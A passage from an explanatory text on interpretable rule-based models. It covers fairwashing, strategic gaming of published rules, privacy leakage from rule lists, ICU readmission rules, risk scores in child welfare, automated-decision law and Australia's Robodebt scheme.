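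A small model is also easy to replace. After the change in recording practice, the county could switch to the missed-court rule without retraining. That rule ignores priors, so it would still be right about 71% of people, against 65.5% for the priors rule, and it would flag 17% of B's non-reoffenders instead of 30%. Hsu and colleagues call this ability to switch models reactive robustness. On the altered records, two models' error rates can differ by at most the share of people on whom they disagree, so a replacement helps only if it makes different predictions. A rule with a threshold of two priors would not help, because it would wrongly flag the same 140 people. In experiments, Hsu and colleagues altered the data to raise the best tree's error and then tried other trees that were nearly as accurate on the original data. The trees whose predictions had differed most from the best tree's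 performed best on the altered data.

Switching to another model requires alternatives. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present an algorithm that finds almost all the nearly optimal small trees for a dataset, using far less time and memory than earlier methods. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* reports that such collections almost always contain trees that are as robust, stable or fair as trees from algorithms designed for those properties.

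The county would also have to notice the problem. It would need to follow the defendants for two years to measure the new false positive rate, but it could count flags every month. The share of group B that the priors rule flags would jump from 19% to 33%.

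## Can a readable model cause harm of its own?

People tend to trust rules they can read, and a company can exploit that trust by publishing fair-looking rules while using different ones. When the published rules are the real ones, people can change their answers to pass, and outsiders can learn something about the people in the training data. Keeping the model secret often fails to prevent these harms and causes other problems.

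### A fair rule list for an unfair model

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term to mean giving people the false impression that a model is fair. In their scenario, people complain about a company's decisions and demand an explanation. The company keeps its black box and looks for a rule list that imitates it closely but treats groups more equally. Rudin objected that a stand-in model must disagree with the black box somewhere, and here the company chooses where.

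The program they wrote to demonstrate this, LaundryML, is a modified version of CORELS. It labels each complainant's record with the black box's decision and then looks for the rule lists with the lowest value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

Disagreement is the share of complainants for whom the list and the black box give different results. Unfairness is the statistical parity gap between two groups, K is the number of rules, and β sets how much fairness counts. Suppose one list disagrees with the black box about 5% of people and has a gap of 15 points. Another list of the same length disagrees about 10% and has a gap of 5 points. Lower scores are better, so at β = 0 the first list is preferred. At β = 0.5 the lists score 0.10 and 0.075 before the length penalty, so the second is preferred. LaundryML produces 50 lists for each setting, and the company can pick whichever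 suits it.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on random forests trained on census income and COMPAS data. They kept the lists with at most half the forest's gap and chose the one with the highest fidelity, the share of people for whom the list and the forest agree.

| | Gap in the black box | Gap in the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

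In the income data, auditing software that ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions placed sex second for the forest and last for the rule list.

The COMPAS imitation gets one decision in four wrong, so an auditor who asked for its fidelity should reject it. The income list is more worrying because its fidelity of 90.8% sounds high. If a list disagrees with the black box about a share d of people, and the two groups are the same size, the list's parity gap can differ from the black box's by as much as 2d. At 90.8% fidelity, that is 18.4 points, so a list with a gap of 5.8 points could be imitating a model with a gap of 24.

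Misleading explanations for one person are even harder to detect, because the rule list has to agree with the black box only about that person. Aïvodji and colleagues studied 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and for whom it treated men and women unequally among similar people. With β set to 0.9, LaundryML found a list for each woman that also rejected her but had no parity gap among people similar to her. A woman who checked her list against the model's decision about her would find that they matched.

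Auditors can best protect themselves by testing the deployed model instead of its stand-in. They can collect the decisions people actually received and calculate the gaps from those, as ProPublica did for COMPAS. If the company says the published rules are the model, auditors can also apply the rules to the same cases, and a single unexplained mismatch disproves the claim.

Detecting fairwashing from the explanation alone is much less promising. The 2019 experiments suggested that fidelity drops slightly on people outside the complaining group, which might have exposed a company. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading explanations also work for people outside that group, and even for other black boxes. They expect detection to be difficult in practice, and propose measuring how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity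 explanations. If faithful explanations of one model could show a gap of anywhere from 2 to 20 points, a company's explanation showing a 2-point gap is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

A company can also change its answers while an auditor is querying the model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests the answers for inconsistencies. On the census income data, the test caught the company 80% of the time when it had altered answers for random members of the protected group, but only 57% of the time when it had shifted scores. Decisions that customers have already received are safer evidence, because the company can no longer change them.

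Withholding explanations would prevent fairwashing, but the unfair model would stay in use and the people it rejected would have nothing to challenge. Fairwashing also works only while the real model is hidden. If a company published one short rule set and secretly used another, customers could notice by applying the published rules to their own cases and comparing the results.

### Passing a rule without changing the facts

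The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor of success at school. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that if schools used this number to select pupils, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. This is gaming, in which people change a feature without changing what it is meant to indicate. Unlike clerical errors, these changes are deliberate and nearly all favour the applicant.

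Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a game between two players. An institution publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with features x reads the rule and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected applicant changes something only if they can pass at a cost below 2.

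Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least $5,000 in savings. Its 1,000 applicants have savings spread evenly from nothing to $10,000, and exactly those with $5,000 or more would repay. An applicant can borrow from a relative to raise the balance for a few days. This costs 0.8 per $1,000, in units where approval is worth 2, so it is worthwhile for anyone less than $2,500 short. The 250 people with between $2,500 and $5,000 therefore pass without becoming more likely to repay, and the bank's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

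A bank that expects applicants to inflate their balances can publish a threshold of $7,500 instead. Everyone with more than $5,000 then finds it worthwhile to reach the threshold, and nobody with less does, so the bank again classifies everyone correctly. But the 250 good applicants with between $5,000 and $7,500 now have to inflate their balances too, which on average uses up half of what approval is worth to them, and the bank rejects any who are too honest to do it.

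Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when an applicant's cost of moving from one state to another is roughly the difference between the values assigned to those states. For general cost functions, the problem is NP-hard. They tested the method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

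Rule sets are particularly vulnerable to gaming because a person has to meet only one rule. If a lender has five rules for approval and one of them is easy to fake, the other four offer no protection. A developer can check for this by finding the easiest way to satisfy each rule and asking whether someone who did so would be a better credit risk.

### Gaming and fairness

Some people can game a rule more easily than others. Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two groups with the same spread of savings, but group A has richer relatives and pays 0.4 per $1,000 to game the rule, while group B pays 0.8. With the threshold at $5,000, the bank would approve half of each group if nobody gamed the rule. With gaming, it approves nearly everyone in A and 75% of B. The rule treats everyone's savings alike but produces a parity gap of 25 points, which an auditor could not find by reading the rule.

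Fixed thresholds also give similar people different outcomes. In the original example, a person with $2,600 pays 1.92 to reach $5,000 and gets the loan, while a person with $2,400 would have to pay 2.08, so does nothing and is refused. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that, under fairly general conditions, any fixed threshold creates such a jump, both in the outcome and in what people pay. They recommend drawing the threshold at random from a range, so that a small difference in savings changes a person's chances only slightly.

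On FICO credit scores, a random threshold reduced the largest ratio of difference in treatment to difference in features between two people from 4.4 to 0.1, while F1 fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school records, the ratio fell from 3.2 to about 0.2, but F1 dropped from 0.680 to 0.545. The gap in approval rates between racial groups in the FICO data stayed at about 36 points. A random threshold also makes a rule set less transparent, because applicants who know the rule and their own savings can no longer work out the result.

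Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, consider whether an institution should reveal the fairness constraint it uses. If it does, members of an advantaged group may exploit the constraint and make the gap between groups larger than it would be with no constraint. The paper proves that, in its model, an institution that keeps the constraint secret accepts fewer qualified people, and everyone puts more effort into misdirected changes. The paper proposes publishing a list of possible constraints, such as statistical parity and equalised odds, without saying which one applies. In tests on four datasets, this led to smaller parity gaps than full disclosure and to more qualified people being accepted than under secrecy.

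The compromise may not last. Lv and colleagues also prove that applicants who keep applying eventually learn the real constraint and then know as much as they would under full disclosure. In the paper's tests of different learning speeds, the parity gap always grew with the number of applications, in one case from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty, though hardly anyone applies for a loan that many times. Designing such a compromise is also difficult in general, since *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that choosing the best set of possible rules to reveal is NP-hard if people's prior beliefs can take any form. A published rule set also leaves less to hide. The capped COMPAS rules, for example, openly set different conditions for Black and white defendants.

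### When people really improve

Publishing a rule can also lead people to do what the institution wants. A defendant who reads the missed-court rule can avoid a flag by attending every hearing, which is what the court wants. Someone who learns that a bank refuses applicants with recent late payments has a reason to pay on time. If a bank checks average savings over a year instead of today's balance, borrowing from a relative to pass becomes much more expensive, while people who save steadily can still pass.

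Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, argue that the difference between gaming and improvement matters for fairness. If people game a rule by changing only their features, the share of each group that reoffends or defaults stays the same, and the conflict between equal error rates and flags that mean the same for each group remains. If people improve by changing their behaviour, those shares can change, and the conflict disappears once the shares are equal.

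Penn and Patty describe how an institution could bring this about. It first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising some decisions, and then adjusts the consequences of a flag, such as the size of a fine, until both groups offend at the same rate. Two people with the same flag might then pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty present this as a trade-off without recommending it, and point out that institutions already base some penalties on income. Basing penalties on race would face a stronger form of the objection to the capped COMPAS rules, because the punishment itself would differ.

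### What a secret rule costs

Institutions often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from past decisions. In Germany, for example, a campaign asked people to donate their credit records to help reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. Suppose the bank sets its threshold at $7,500 to allow for gaming but keeps it secret, and applicants hear from friends that $5,000 is enough. Those with between $5,000 and $7,500 change nothing, so the bank refuses 250 people who would have repaid. Those with between $2,500 and $5,000 pay to reach $5,000 and are refused anyway. The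 bank is right about 75% of applicants, compared with 100% if they knew the threshold, so the price of opacity is 25 percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a lender loses by keeping its rule secret, using about 20,000 loan applications to Prosper, an American lending platform. They simulated applicants who guessed the rule from other people's results and adjusted features such as their available credit. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few results, and by about four when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, the lender also refused about half of the good applicants it would have approved under a published rule.

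Prosper also had a social network, which let the researchers trace how users might learn the rule from their friends. One user would have got a loan by reporting her true features, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused. People with few contacts generally fared worse, so keeping the rule secret can favour people with many.

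These results apply to a lender that has already raised its threshold because it expects gaming. If nobody knew anything about the rule, the lender could keep the $5,000 threshold and judge every applicant correctly, because no one would know what to change. Secrecy can work for a rule that is new and rarely used, but it is unlikely to work for a lender that handles thousands of applications. It also doesn't help with conditions that people cannot change, such as age.

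### What rules reveal about the training data

A rule list is a summary of the records an algorithm learned from, so anyone who reads it learns something about those records. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, work out how much. They give a rule list that CORELS learned from five records with three yes-or-no features. With medical labels added for illustration, it reads:

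1. If the patient smokes and is over 60, predict complications (2 patients, both with complications).
2. Otherwise, if the patient is vaccinated, predict no complications (2 patients, neither with complications).
3. Otherwise, predict complications (1 patient, with complications).

The brackets show the training cases that fall under each line. A stranger who knows only which features the hospital recorded starts with eight possible combinations for each patient. The list reduces this to two for each of the two patients under rule 1, because only their vaccination status remains unknown. The patients under rule 2 are vaccinated and the last patient is unvaccinated, but none of them is both a smoker and over 60, so each has three possible combinations.

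The measure compares the uncertainty that remains with the uncertainty at the start:

Dist = Σ log₂(combinations still possible) / Σ log₂(combinations possible at the start)

Both sums run over the people in the training data, and the formula treats all remaining combinations as equally likely. A value of 1 means the model reveals nothing, and 0 means a reader can reconstruct every record. Here Dist is (1 + 1 + 1.58 + 1.58 + 1.58)/15, or about 0.45, so the list removes 55% of the uncertainty. The share is this high because there are only three features.

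The reconstructed records have no names, but a reader may be able to work out whose they are. Anyone who knows that their 65-year-old neighbour smokes and was one of the five patients can tell from rule 1 that the neighbour had complications.

Ferry and colleagues compared rule lists from CORELS with lists from a greedy algorithm, which adds the rule that looks best at each step without revising earlier choices. They used the census and COMPAS data, with up to ten rules and one condition per rule. At the same accuracy, the CORELS lists consistently revealed less about the training data. At the same length, they revealed more but were also much more accurate. Decision trees showed the same pattern. A developer who searches for the best short model instead of building one greedily therefore gains some privacy without losing accuracy.

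The loss of privacy is uneven. In the largest CORELS lists for the census data, the rules removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about some people and more than 40% about others. The data had 24 yes-or-no features, so a list reveals one feature (about 4%) for someone classified by the first rule and ten (about 42%) for someone who reaches the end of a ten-rule list. Ferry and colleagues leave open whether the most exposed people come disproportionately from particular groups.

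Fairness training can add to the leak. Ferry and colleagues cite attacks in which someone who knows that a model meets a fairness constraint uses that fact to better guess the protected attributes of people in its training data. So even if a developer keeps race out of the rules and uses it only to cap the gap between groups, announcing the cap may help someone infer the race of people in the data.

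Keeping a model's rules completely secret would not remove the privacy risk. Ferry and colleagues describe earlier attacks that inferred private facts about people in the training data from the confidence values a model returned. Secrecy would also prevent patients and doctors from checking a hospital's rules, which is a serious loss for only partial protection.

A better compromise is to publish the rules but withhold the counts, or at least to drop rules that cover only a handful of people. For most rule sets, readers lose little without the counts, although they can no longer see how much evidence supports each rule. The loss is greater for Yang and van Leeuwen's TURS, because readers need the counts to work out predictions when rules overlap. A hospital using such a model could give the exact counts to an auditor in confidence and publish rounded ones, which would let patients reproduce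 their results approximately.

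## Does it matter whether rules explore data or make decisions?

Suppose a rule predicts a 22% chance that an intensive-care patient with high urea and fast breathing will return within a week of leaving. A researcher can treat it as a hypothesis about why patients relapse, a doctor can treat it as advice when deciding whether to discharge someone, and software can apply it automatically to block discharges. If the pattern is false, the researcher wastes some work, but the software keeps the wrong patients in scarce beds until somebody notices.

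### Five rules from a Leiden intensive care unit

The rule is real. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, learned it from admissions to Leiden University Medical Center between January 2011 and January 2020. They used TURS, the method that lets overlapping rules apply without ranking them. After leaving out stays under 12 hours, patients who died in intensive care and direct transfers to other hospitals, they had 12,172 admissions with 550 features each. About 7% led to readmission to intensive or medium care within seven days. From 9,737 of these admissions, TURS produced five rules:

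| Condition | Chance of readmission | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
| Longest clotting time at least 43.1, and average urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Average white cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
| At least 6 potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
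| At least 2 platelet counts in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and admitted after heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None of these | 5.9% | 3,220 |

On the remaining 2,435 admissions, the TURS rules had an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.752 for XGBoost, a black-box model made of many trees. An ordinary decision tree with 27 rules scored 0.686, a difference from TURS that is within the margin of error. The gap of about five points between TURS and XGBoost would be a real loss in a tool used to decide which patients to discharge. It matters much less to a researcher who wants to know which kinds of patients relapse, because XGBoost gives no short list of groups to study.

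Rules also suit exploration because other people can check them. A doctor elsewhere can count how many patients with high urea and fast breathing come back and compare the share with 22%. A black box may give every patient a different probability, which is harder to check this way because two patients are seldom identical. Researchers can also find new questions by looking at the patients who meet a rule. Those who met the first rule had stayed a median of 9.6 days, compared with 1.1 days for all patients, so a researcher might ask whether the long stay explains the risk better than the high urea does.

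*Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning* (Yang, 2024) describes a pilot in which a hospital expert rejected two of the five rules. For each, the algorithm searched for a replacement without the feature the expert disliked. The rule on platelet counts barely changed, with the number of white cell tests replacing the number of platelet tests. The algorithm replaced the rule on high white cell counts, which covered 464 patients at 16.2% risk, with a rule covering 839 patients at 3.0% risk who had no inflammation test recorded near the end of their stay. The AUC fell from 0.705 to 0.704.

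The second swap would make little difference in a tool that only predicts. But this instability is a serious problem in exploratory research, because one rule points to infection and the other to doctors' decisions about testing. When such different rules predict equally well, an analyst cannot conclude that the features in the chosen rule are the ones that matter, or that the missing ones do not. Unfairness does little direct damage in exploration, since no patient's treatment depends on the rule yet.

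### How luck produces rules

With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 100 rules with one condition, 4,950 with two and 161,700 with three, or 166,750 in all. Suppose an analyst tests every rule at the usual 5% level, accepting a rule if luck alone would produce so strong a pattern in only 5% of samples. If none of the features is related to the outcome, about 8,300 worthless rules would pass. The Leiden search was larger, with 550 features and up to 20 thresholds for each, which makes as many as 11,000 possible conditions and some 60 million pairs of them.

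The simplest safeguard is to search for rules in one part of the data and test them on another. A worthless rule that passed the first test has a 5% chance of passing the second, so about 415 of the 8,300 would pass both. Held-out data is therefore a good safeguard only if few rules reach the second test. Even with five worthless rules, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, if the tests are independent. Held-out data also shows whether a rule's printed probability was too extreme, and by how much. In Yang's comparison, the probabilities of the TURS rules differed by 0.6 percentage points between the training and test data, compared with 3.1 for the decision tree and 4.1 for CN2, which had 851 rules.

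The analyst can also demand stronger evidence from each rule. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 166,750 tests, a rule covering 500 of the Leiden patients would need a readmission rate of about 13% to pass, instead of about 9% for a single test. This stricter threshold also rejects real but modest patterns. The five Leiden rules pass even a correction for all 60 million pairs, which requires a rule to be about six standard errors from the average. The weakest of the five, the rule on white cells, is almost eight away.

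The bit count that TURS minimises also guards against chance patterns. With 550 features to choose from, each condition in the Leiden data adds roughly 15 bits to the count. Suppose 8 of the 50 patients who meet some condition were readmitted, where 3 or 4 would be normal. This happens by chance about 2% of the time, so it passes a 5% test, but TURS would reject a rule for these patients because it would save only about 3 bits in recording their outcomes. The rule on urea and breathing saves about 85 bits and adds about 30. A chance pattern saves k bits with a probability of very roughly 1 in 2ᵏ, so requiring a condition to save at least 15 bits works much like a Bonferroni correction for some 30,000 possible conditions.

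These safeguards cannot show that a pattern holds in another hospital. van Gemert, van den Boogaard and colleagues identified ten groups of intensive-care patients of whom at least 80% died within six months, mostly patients with impaired consciousness or little urine output. When they checked the groups on outside data, mortality in the typical group changed by only a percentage point or two, but in one of the ten it fell below 80%.

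### Why a pattern is not a cause

The fourth Leiden rule gives a 13.1% risk to patients who had at least six potassium tests on their first day. Yang and colleagues suggest that doctors test more often when a patient is unstable, so a high count reflects their concern. The rule is sound for predicting risk, but it would be absurd to use it as a reason to order fewer tests, because halving the number would leave the patients just as ill and make the rule useless.

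*Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (Li, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a United Nations researcher who wants to raise technology workers' pay and looks for rules in a survey of software developers. An ordinary rule learner finds that straight people living in the United States earn more. Their pay reflects the American economy, so the rule doesn't give the researcher anything to recommend.

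Li and colleagues instead look for rules that combine a group with an action. For each combination, they estimate how much the action would raise pay by comparing people in the group who took it with people who did not, adjusting for factors that affect both the action and pay. To determine what to adjust for, an expert or another algorithm has to draw a diagram of which features influence which. One rule recommends that students major in computer science, for an estimated gain of $22,174 a year. Another recommends that people aged 25 to 34 with dependents work as front-end developers, for an estimated gain of $44,009.

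These figures are reliable only if the diagram is correct. If talented programmers tend to choose computer science and also earn more because of their talent, and the survey has no measure of talent, the method will attribute some of the effect of talent to the degree. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but nobody can assign people to degrees at random. Such a rule is therefore still a hypothesis, though a better one than the rule about straight Americans.

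A causal rule can also be unfair. For people in countries with weak economies, the expected gain from the unconstrained rules was only about $13,000, so following them would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Li and colleagues therefore limit the difference in expected gains between these people and others. Under these limits, one rule advises people with six to eight years of coding experience to get a computer science degree, with an estimated gain of $14,900 for people in poorer countries and $17,800 for everyone else.

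Someone who has to ration a treatment needs to know who benefits from it, which is not the same as knowing who is at risk. Suppose an extra day in intensive care lowers the readmission risk of one group from 22% to 21% and of another from 13% to 8%. A rule learned from readmissions would give the extra day to the first group, though it would prevent five times as many readmissions in the second. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, learns rule sets for the second purpose. The algorithm starts from estimates of how much each person gains and favours groups that are both large and responsive, roughly by maximising

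(share of people covered)^α × (average gain in the group)

The analyst chooses α (alpha). At α = 0 only the gain counts, so a group of 10% who gain 8 points ranks above a group of 40% who gain 5. At α = 0.5 the scores are 2.5 and 3.2, so the larger group ranks higher. Chiu warns that overfitting is worst for small groups with large apparent gains, since combinations of conditions can look important in one sample but not in the next. The remedy is again to find the group in one half of the data and measure its gain in the other.

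### Advice that caseworkers mostly set aside

When a prediction serves as advice, its effect depends on the person who receives it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied this in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a risk under 5%, and a score of 20 meant 35%. The score came from a regression on 460 predictors, not a rule set, and the caseworkers did not see its formula, so the study is evidence about how people treat advice rather than how they read rules.

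Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. A team spent about 12 minutes on each report and looked at the score only after discussing the case. If the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. They had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a high or low score didn't match their view, they usually explained it away. The study found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were high, 16 and 20, and in both cases the team had planned to take no further action.

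Across all the reports, there was no detectable link between scores and decisions, but the sample is too small to rule one out. A score ten points higher could still have raised the odds of an investigation by up to 80%. The study also covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

A printed rule set would have cleared up some of the caseworkers' misunderstandings. For example, they expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. They were right, though, in their main objection that the score was calculated from past records without using the new report, so it could not reflect an injury the child had just suffered. A rule set learned from the same records would have the same gap, and reading it would only make the gap easier to see. A rule set would also replace the unhelpful score of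 12 with a yes or a no, which sounds more useful but hides that the case is near the cutoff.

Advice does sometimes change decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score with the case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and hardly changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the evaluation found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The results differed from those in Douglas County, possibly because the teams there had already made up their minds when they saw the score. Deciding before seeing the score protects people from copying a bad prediction, as the laboratory experiments with flats suggested, but it may also lead them to ignore an accurate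 one.

Misreading a rule therefore matters most when the rule is advice, and misreading includes dismissing the rule for a bad reason. Unfairness can also enter through the person who receives the advice. In the invented county, the priors rule wrongly flags 30% of non-reoffenders in group A and 10% in group B. If judges follow 90% of the flags in A but half of those in B, they detain 27% of non-reoffenders in A and 5% in B. The difference between the groups grows from threefold to more than fivefold, and an auditor who tested only the rule would miss the increase.

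### What the law requires of automatic decisions

Lawmakers restricted automatic decisions long before machine learning became common. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Article 22 of the GDPR now restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of an online loan application. It allows these decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to have a human step in, give their side and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use data on health, ethnicity and similar matters.

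An agency cannot avoid Article 22 by adding an official who approves everything, because European regulators require human involvement to be more than "a token review". The Douglas County meetings would easily meet this requirement. An agency should record how long its staff take and how often they overrule the rule, because a clerk who accepts every flag within seconds would not meet the requirement.

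Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have widened these duties. In December 2023 the court held that a credit score from SCHUFA, the German scoring company, can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or court and cannot just refuse to answer. The court added that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. A short rule set would be much easier to explain, though a list of 156 rules might be inadequate for the same reason.

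An automatic decision can be unlawful even when its rule is easy to read. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and it shut some low-rated drivers out permanently. A rule that denies work to drivers with low ratings is simple, but according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the problem was that no human intervened in decisions that cost drivers their income. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that the authority also found Uber had told drivers too little. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

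The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in credit assessment, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Developers must check their data for bias, manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and according to the National Law Review they now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses. Until then, a European bank's scoring model has to satisfy the GDPR but not the Act's requirements on bias.

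Since February 2026, British law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data such as health data. California's requirements for automated decisions start in January 2027. American lenders have a narrower and much older duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a person or a program made the decision. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. A rule set that describes who is refused supplies such reasons directly.

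Unfairness matters most when a rule decides by itself, because any difference in its error rates between groups becomes a difference in outcomes. Small data errors near a threshold also do more harm, because nobody checks the file and notices, for example, that a prior conviction belongs to someone else. Misreading the rule doesn't affect the decision, since the software applies the conditions exactly, but it can still stop people from contesting the decision.

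### When a finding becomes a policy

The Leiden model is not in use, and Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready* notes that it is not meant to replace clinical judgment. Yang and colleagues say that it must be tested with clinicians before it is used. But a one-line rule can spread without those tests. Managers who are short of beds could add the fifth rule to the discharge form, letting heart surgery patients leave early if they have had two platelet counts and their urea is below 9.2. The 1.9% risk would seem to justify this change.

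The rule would not be a sound basis for a discharge form, because the data contain only patients whom doctors had already judged ready to leave. Their low readmission rate depends partly on that judgment, and patients whom the form sends home earlier may do much worse. The rule also uses the last urea value before discharge, which can be identified only after someone has decided to discharge the patient. And doctors who learned that having two platelet counts helps a patient qualify for discharge would have a reason to order a second one to free a bed.

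The same records have a flaw that is acceptable in exploratory analysis if it is noted, but not in a policy. Yang and colleagues had no data on orders not to resuscitate or intubate. Patients with such orders generally do not go back to intensive care, so some who were dying probably count as successful discharges. Basing decisions on Van Gemert and colleagues' groups would be even riskier. If doctors withheld treatment from patients because a rule gave them an 80% chance of dying, more of these patients would die, which would make the rule look correct the next time it was checked.

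Moving a rule into a handbook may also weaken legal protection. The recitals of the AI Act exclude systems that follow rules defined solely by people, so an agency could argue that a learned rule became an ordinary policy once an official wrote it down. The GDPR leaves less room for this argument, because Article 22 depends on whether a person meaningfully took part in the decision, wherever the rule came from. After the SCHUFA ruling, calling the rule advice does not help the agency either if staff nearly always follow it.

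A hospital that wants to use such a rule should first test both the rule's predictions and the decisions it would lead to. It could give the rule to randomly chosen teams, as Northampton County did with its score, and compare deaths and readmissions between teams with and without it, separately for the kinds of patients the rule might be unfair to. Few hospitals would do this for a rule that is only a line on a form, so a named person should have to approve the change from finding to policy.

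## What happened when governments used readable systems to assess benefit claims?

A benefits agency can apply one simple rule to millions of people, many of whom have neither the money nor the time to dispute a mistake. Australia, South Africa and Amsterdam have used or tested readable systems to assess claims, and a public inquiry, a court judgment and a journalistic investigation describe in detail what went wrong. None of the three systems was a learned rule set. Officials wrote the Australian and South African rules. Amsterdam's model was learned from data, but it added up scores read from a curve for each feature instead of applying rules.

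### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, which recipients reported to the department. The tax office had a record of what employers had paid each person over a longer period, often the whole tax year.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they failed to.

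The law required the department to base each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. Robodebt instead calculated it from their annual income divided by 26, which gives the same amount only if they earned the same every fortnight.

Suppose a student receives $500 a fortnight in benefits from July to December, earns nothing and reports this truthfully. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights and assigns her $1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 reduces it by $450. The department would then claim 13 × $450 = $5,850, plus a 10% penalty of $585, although she owes nothing. The benefit rates are invented, but the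 situation is common. An expert who advised the later inquiry noted on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The government set up a Royal Commission in 2022 to investigate the scheme. According to extracts from its report in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review by staff, who contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt replaced this with an online process for 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. The Commission pointed out that a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money.

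The department also moved the burden of proof to recipients, who had to document their earnings from up to five years before, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. It left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, and the software averaged the income of those who did not. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online process.

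Over the life of the Robodebt scheme, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of roughly $4,000 per person. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Who could read the Robodebt formula

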